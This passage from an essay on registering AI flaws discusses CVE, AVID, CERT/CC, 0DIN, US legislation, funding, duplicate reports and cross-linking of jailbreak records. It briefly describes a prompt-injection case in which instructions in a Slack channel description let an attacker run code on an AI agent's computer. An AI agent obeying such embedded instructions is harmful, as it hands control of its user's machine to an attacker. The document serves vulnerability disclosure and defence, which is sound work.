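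A CNA that specialised in AI agents would be a smaller change. It might judge prompt injections more consistently than hundreds of suppliers do. But it would have to apply the same definition of a vulnerability as every other CNA, and suppliers would still have the first chance to assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so it would do little for jailbreaks. CVE also already numbers many agent flaws. AVID's list includes 34 CVE Records for one agent, OpenClaw, all dated between 1 and 21 February 2026. In one, an attacker could run code on the agent's computer by putting instructions in the description of a Slack channel.

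In May 2024, US Senators Warner and Tillis introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have required CISA and NIST to start changing the CVE Program and the NVD within 180 days. Both were to cover AI security vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable" and develop separate procedures for any that did not fit. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

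Even if the bill had passed, most jailbreaks might have stayed off the list. The bill defined an AI security vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, much as CVE does, but left out CVE's clause about security policies. Safety failures would have gone into a separate, voluntary database of incidents.

Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced a newer, broader bill, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), in June 2026. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws of all kinds, help develop common definitions and support a national database. Knight (2026) reported in WIRED's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that some of the people behind FLARE-AI advised on the bill. NIST has already cut back the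 data it adds to ordinary CVE Records, so a new database would need its own money and staff.

### What a registry would need to succeed

A registry can publish a number for a flaw without the developer's help, but it needs the developer to say when a hosted model changed and whether a repair worked. Developers have little reason to share this information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a third party could offer them incentives, such as a fixed period of secrecy in which to make repairs and shared data for training classifiers. The third party would later publish, for each model, how many jailbreaks people had found, how serious they were and how long repairs took. A buyer comparing two chatbots might find these figures more useful than a list of numbered techniques, although a model that attracted more testers would look worse.

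Funding is just as uncertain. CVE has always had a government sponsor. LVE relied on contributions through GitHub and seems to have lasted only a few months. 0DIN has paying customers but keeps most of its records for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to fund the bounties that their proposed third party would pay. That seems fair, since the developers would benefit, but it would work only if they had no say in how the third party graded their models.

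A registry also has to recognise duplicate reports. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI systems, warned in Knight's article that reporting schemes can attract large numbers of minor issues. FLARE-AI might make this worse at first. If one researcher sends a jailbreak to five databases, each may give it a number, and five researchers who find the same jailbreak could produce 25 numbers. Reporting a flaw would take less work, but there would be more duplicate records to match.

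Finally, security tools must be able to use the number. A scanner that matches installed versions can't use "Multiple Model". AVID's software is meant to pass information to development teams, and a team could use AVID's records to choose tests for a new chatbot. If a company has bought access to someone else's chatbot, its tool would need data on which model the service was running that day, which only the supplier can provide.

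In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call for clear standards on how to classify AI weaknesses and fit them into existing vulnerability management. AVID's decision to stop adding vulnerabilities suggests that these standards are needed. But a registry can work without waiting for a perfect definition, as CVE did.

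### Broader coverage or a single list

Separate registries have advantages for flaws in models. They can accept a jailbreak or a biased output without deciding what counts as a security policy, and they can try different ways of counting flaws. A bad method at AVID wouldn't affect anyone's patch deadlines. The CVE Program can't experiment so freely, because companies and governments have built their procedures around CVE IDs.

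The advantages are much weaker for ordinary bugs. AVID's 93 copies of CVE Records may be convenient for someone who wants everything about AI in one place, but a copy can go out of date when the original changes. AVID does keep the CVE ID in the title or description, so a reader can find the original and a program can remove the duplicate.

It would help if every registry linked its jailbreak records to those in other registries. An AVID report on "Hex Recipe Book" could give the number of the 0DIN record and of any CERT/CC note, and those could link back. This would take little work and would not require the registries to agree on a taxonomy. It is close to what Mann and Christey proposed for vulnerability databases in 1999.

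CERT/CC seems the best organization to assign the shared number for a jailbreak that affects several companies. It has accepted vulnerability reports since 1988, already notifies suppliers, and has assigned numbers to two jailbreaks. Its staff also helped develop FLARE-AI, which can send reports to CERT/CC. AVID could then hold the test results, and the AI Incident Database could record any harm that followed. If the jailbreak also exposed a customer's data, the supplier could assign a CVE ID for that product, and CERT/CC could cite it in its note.
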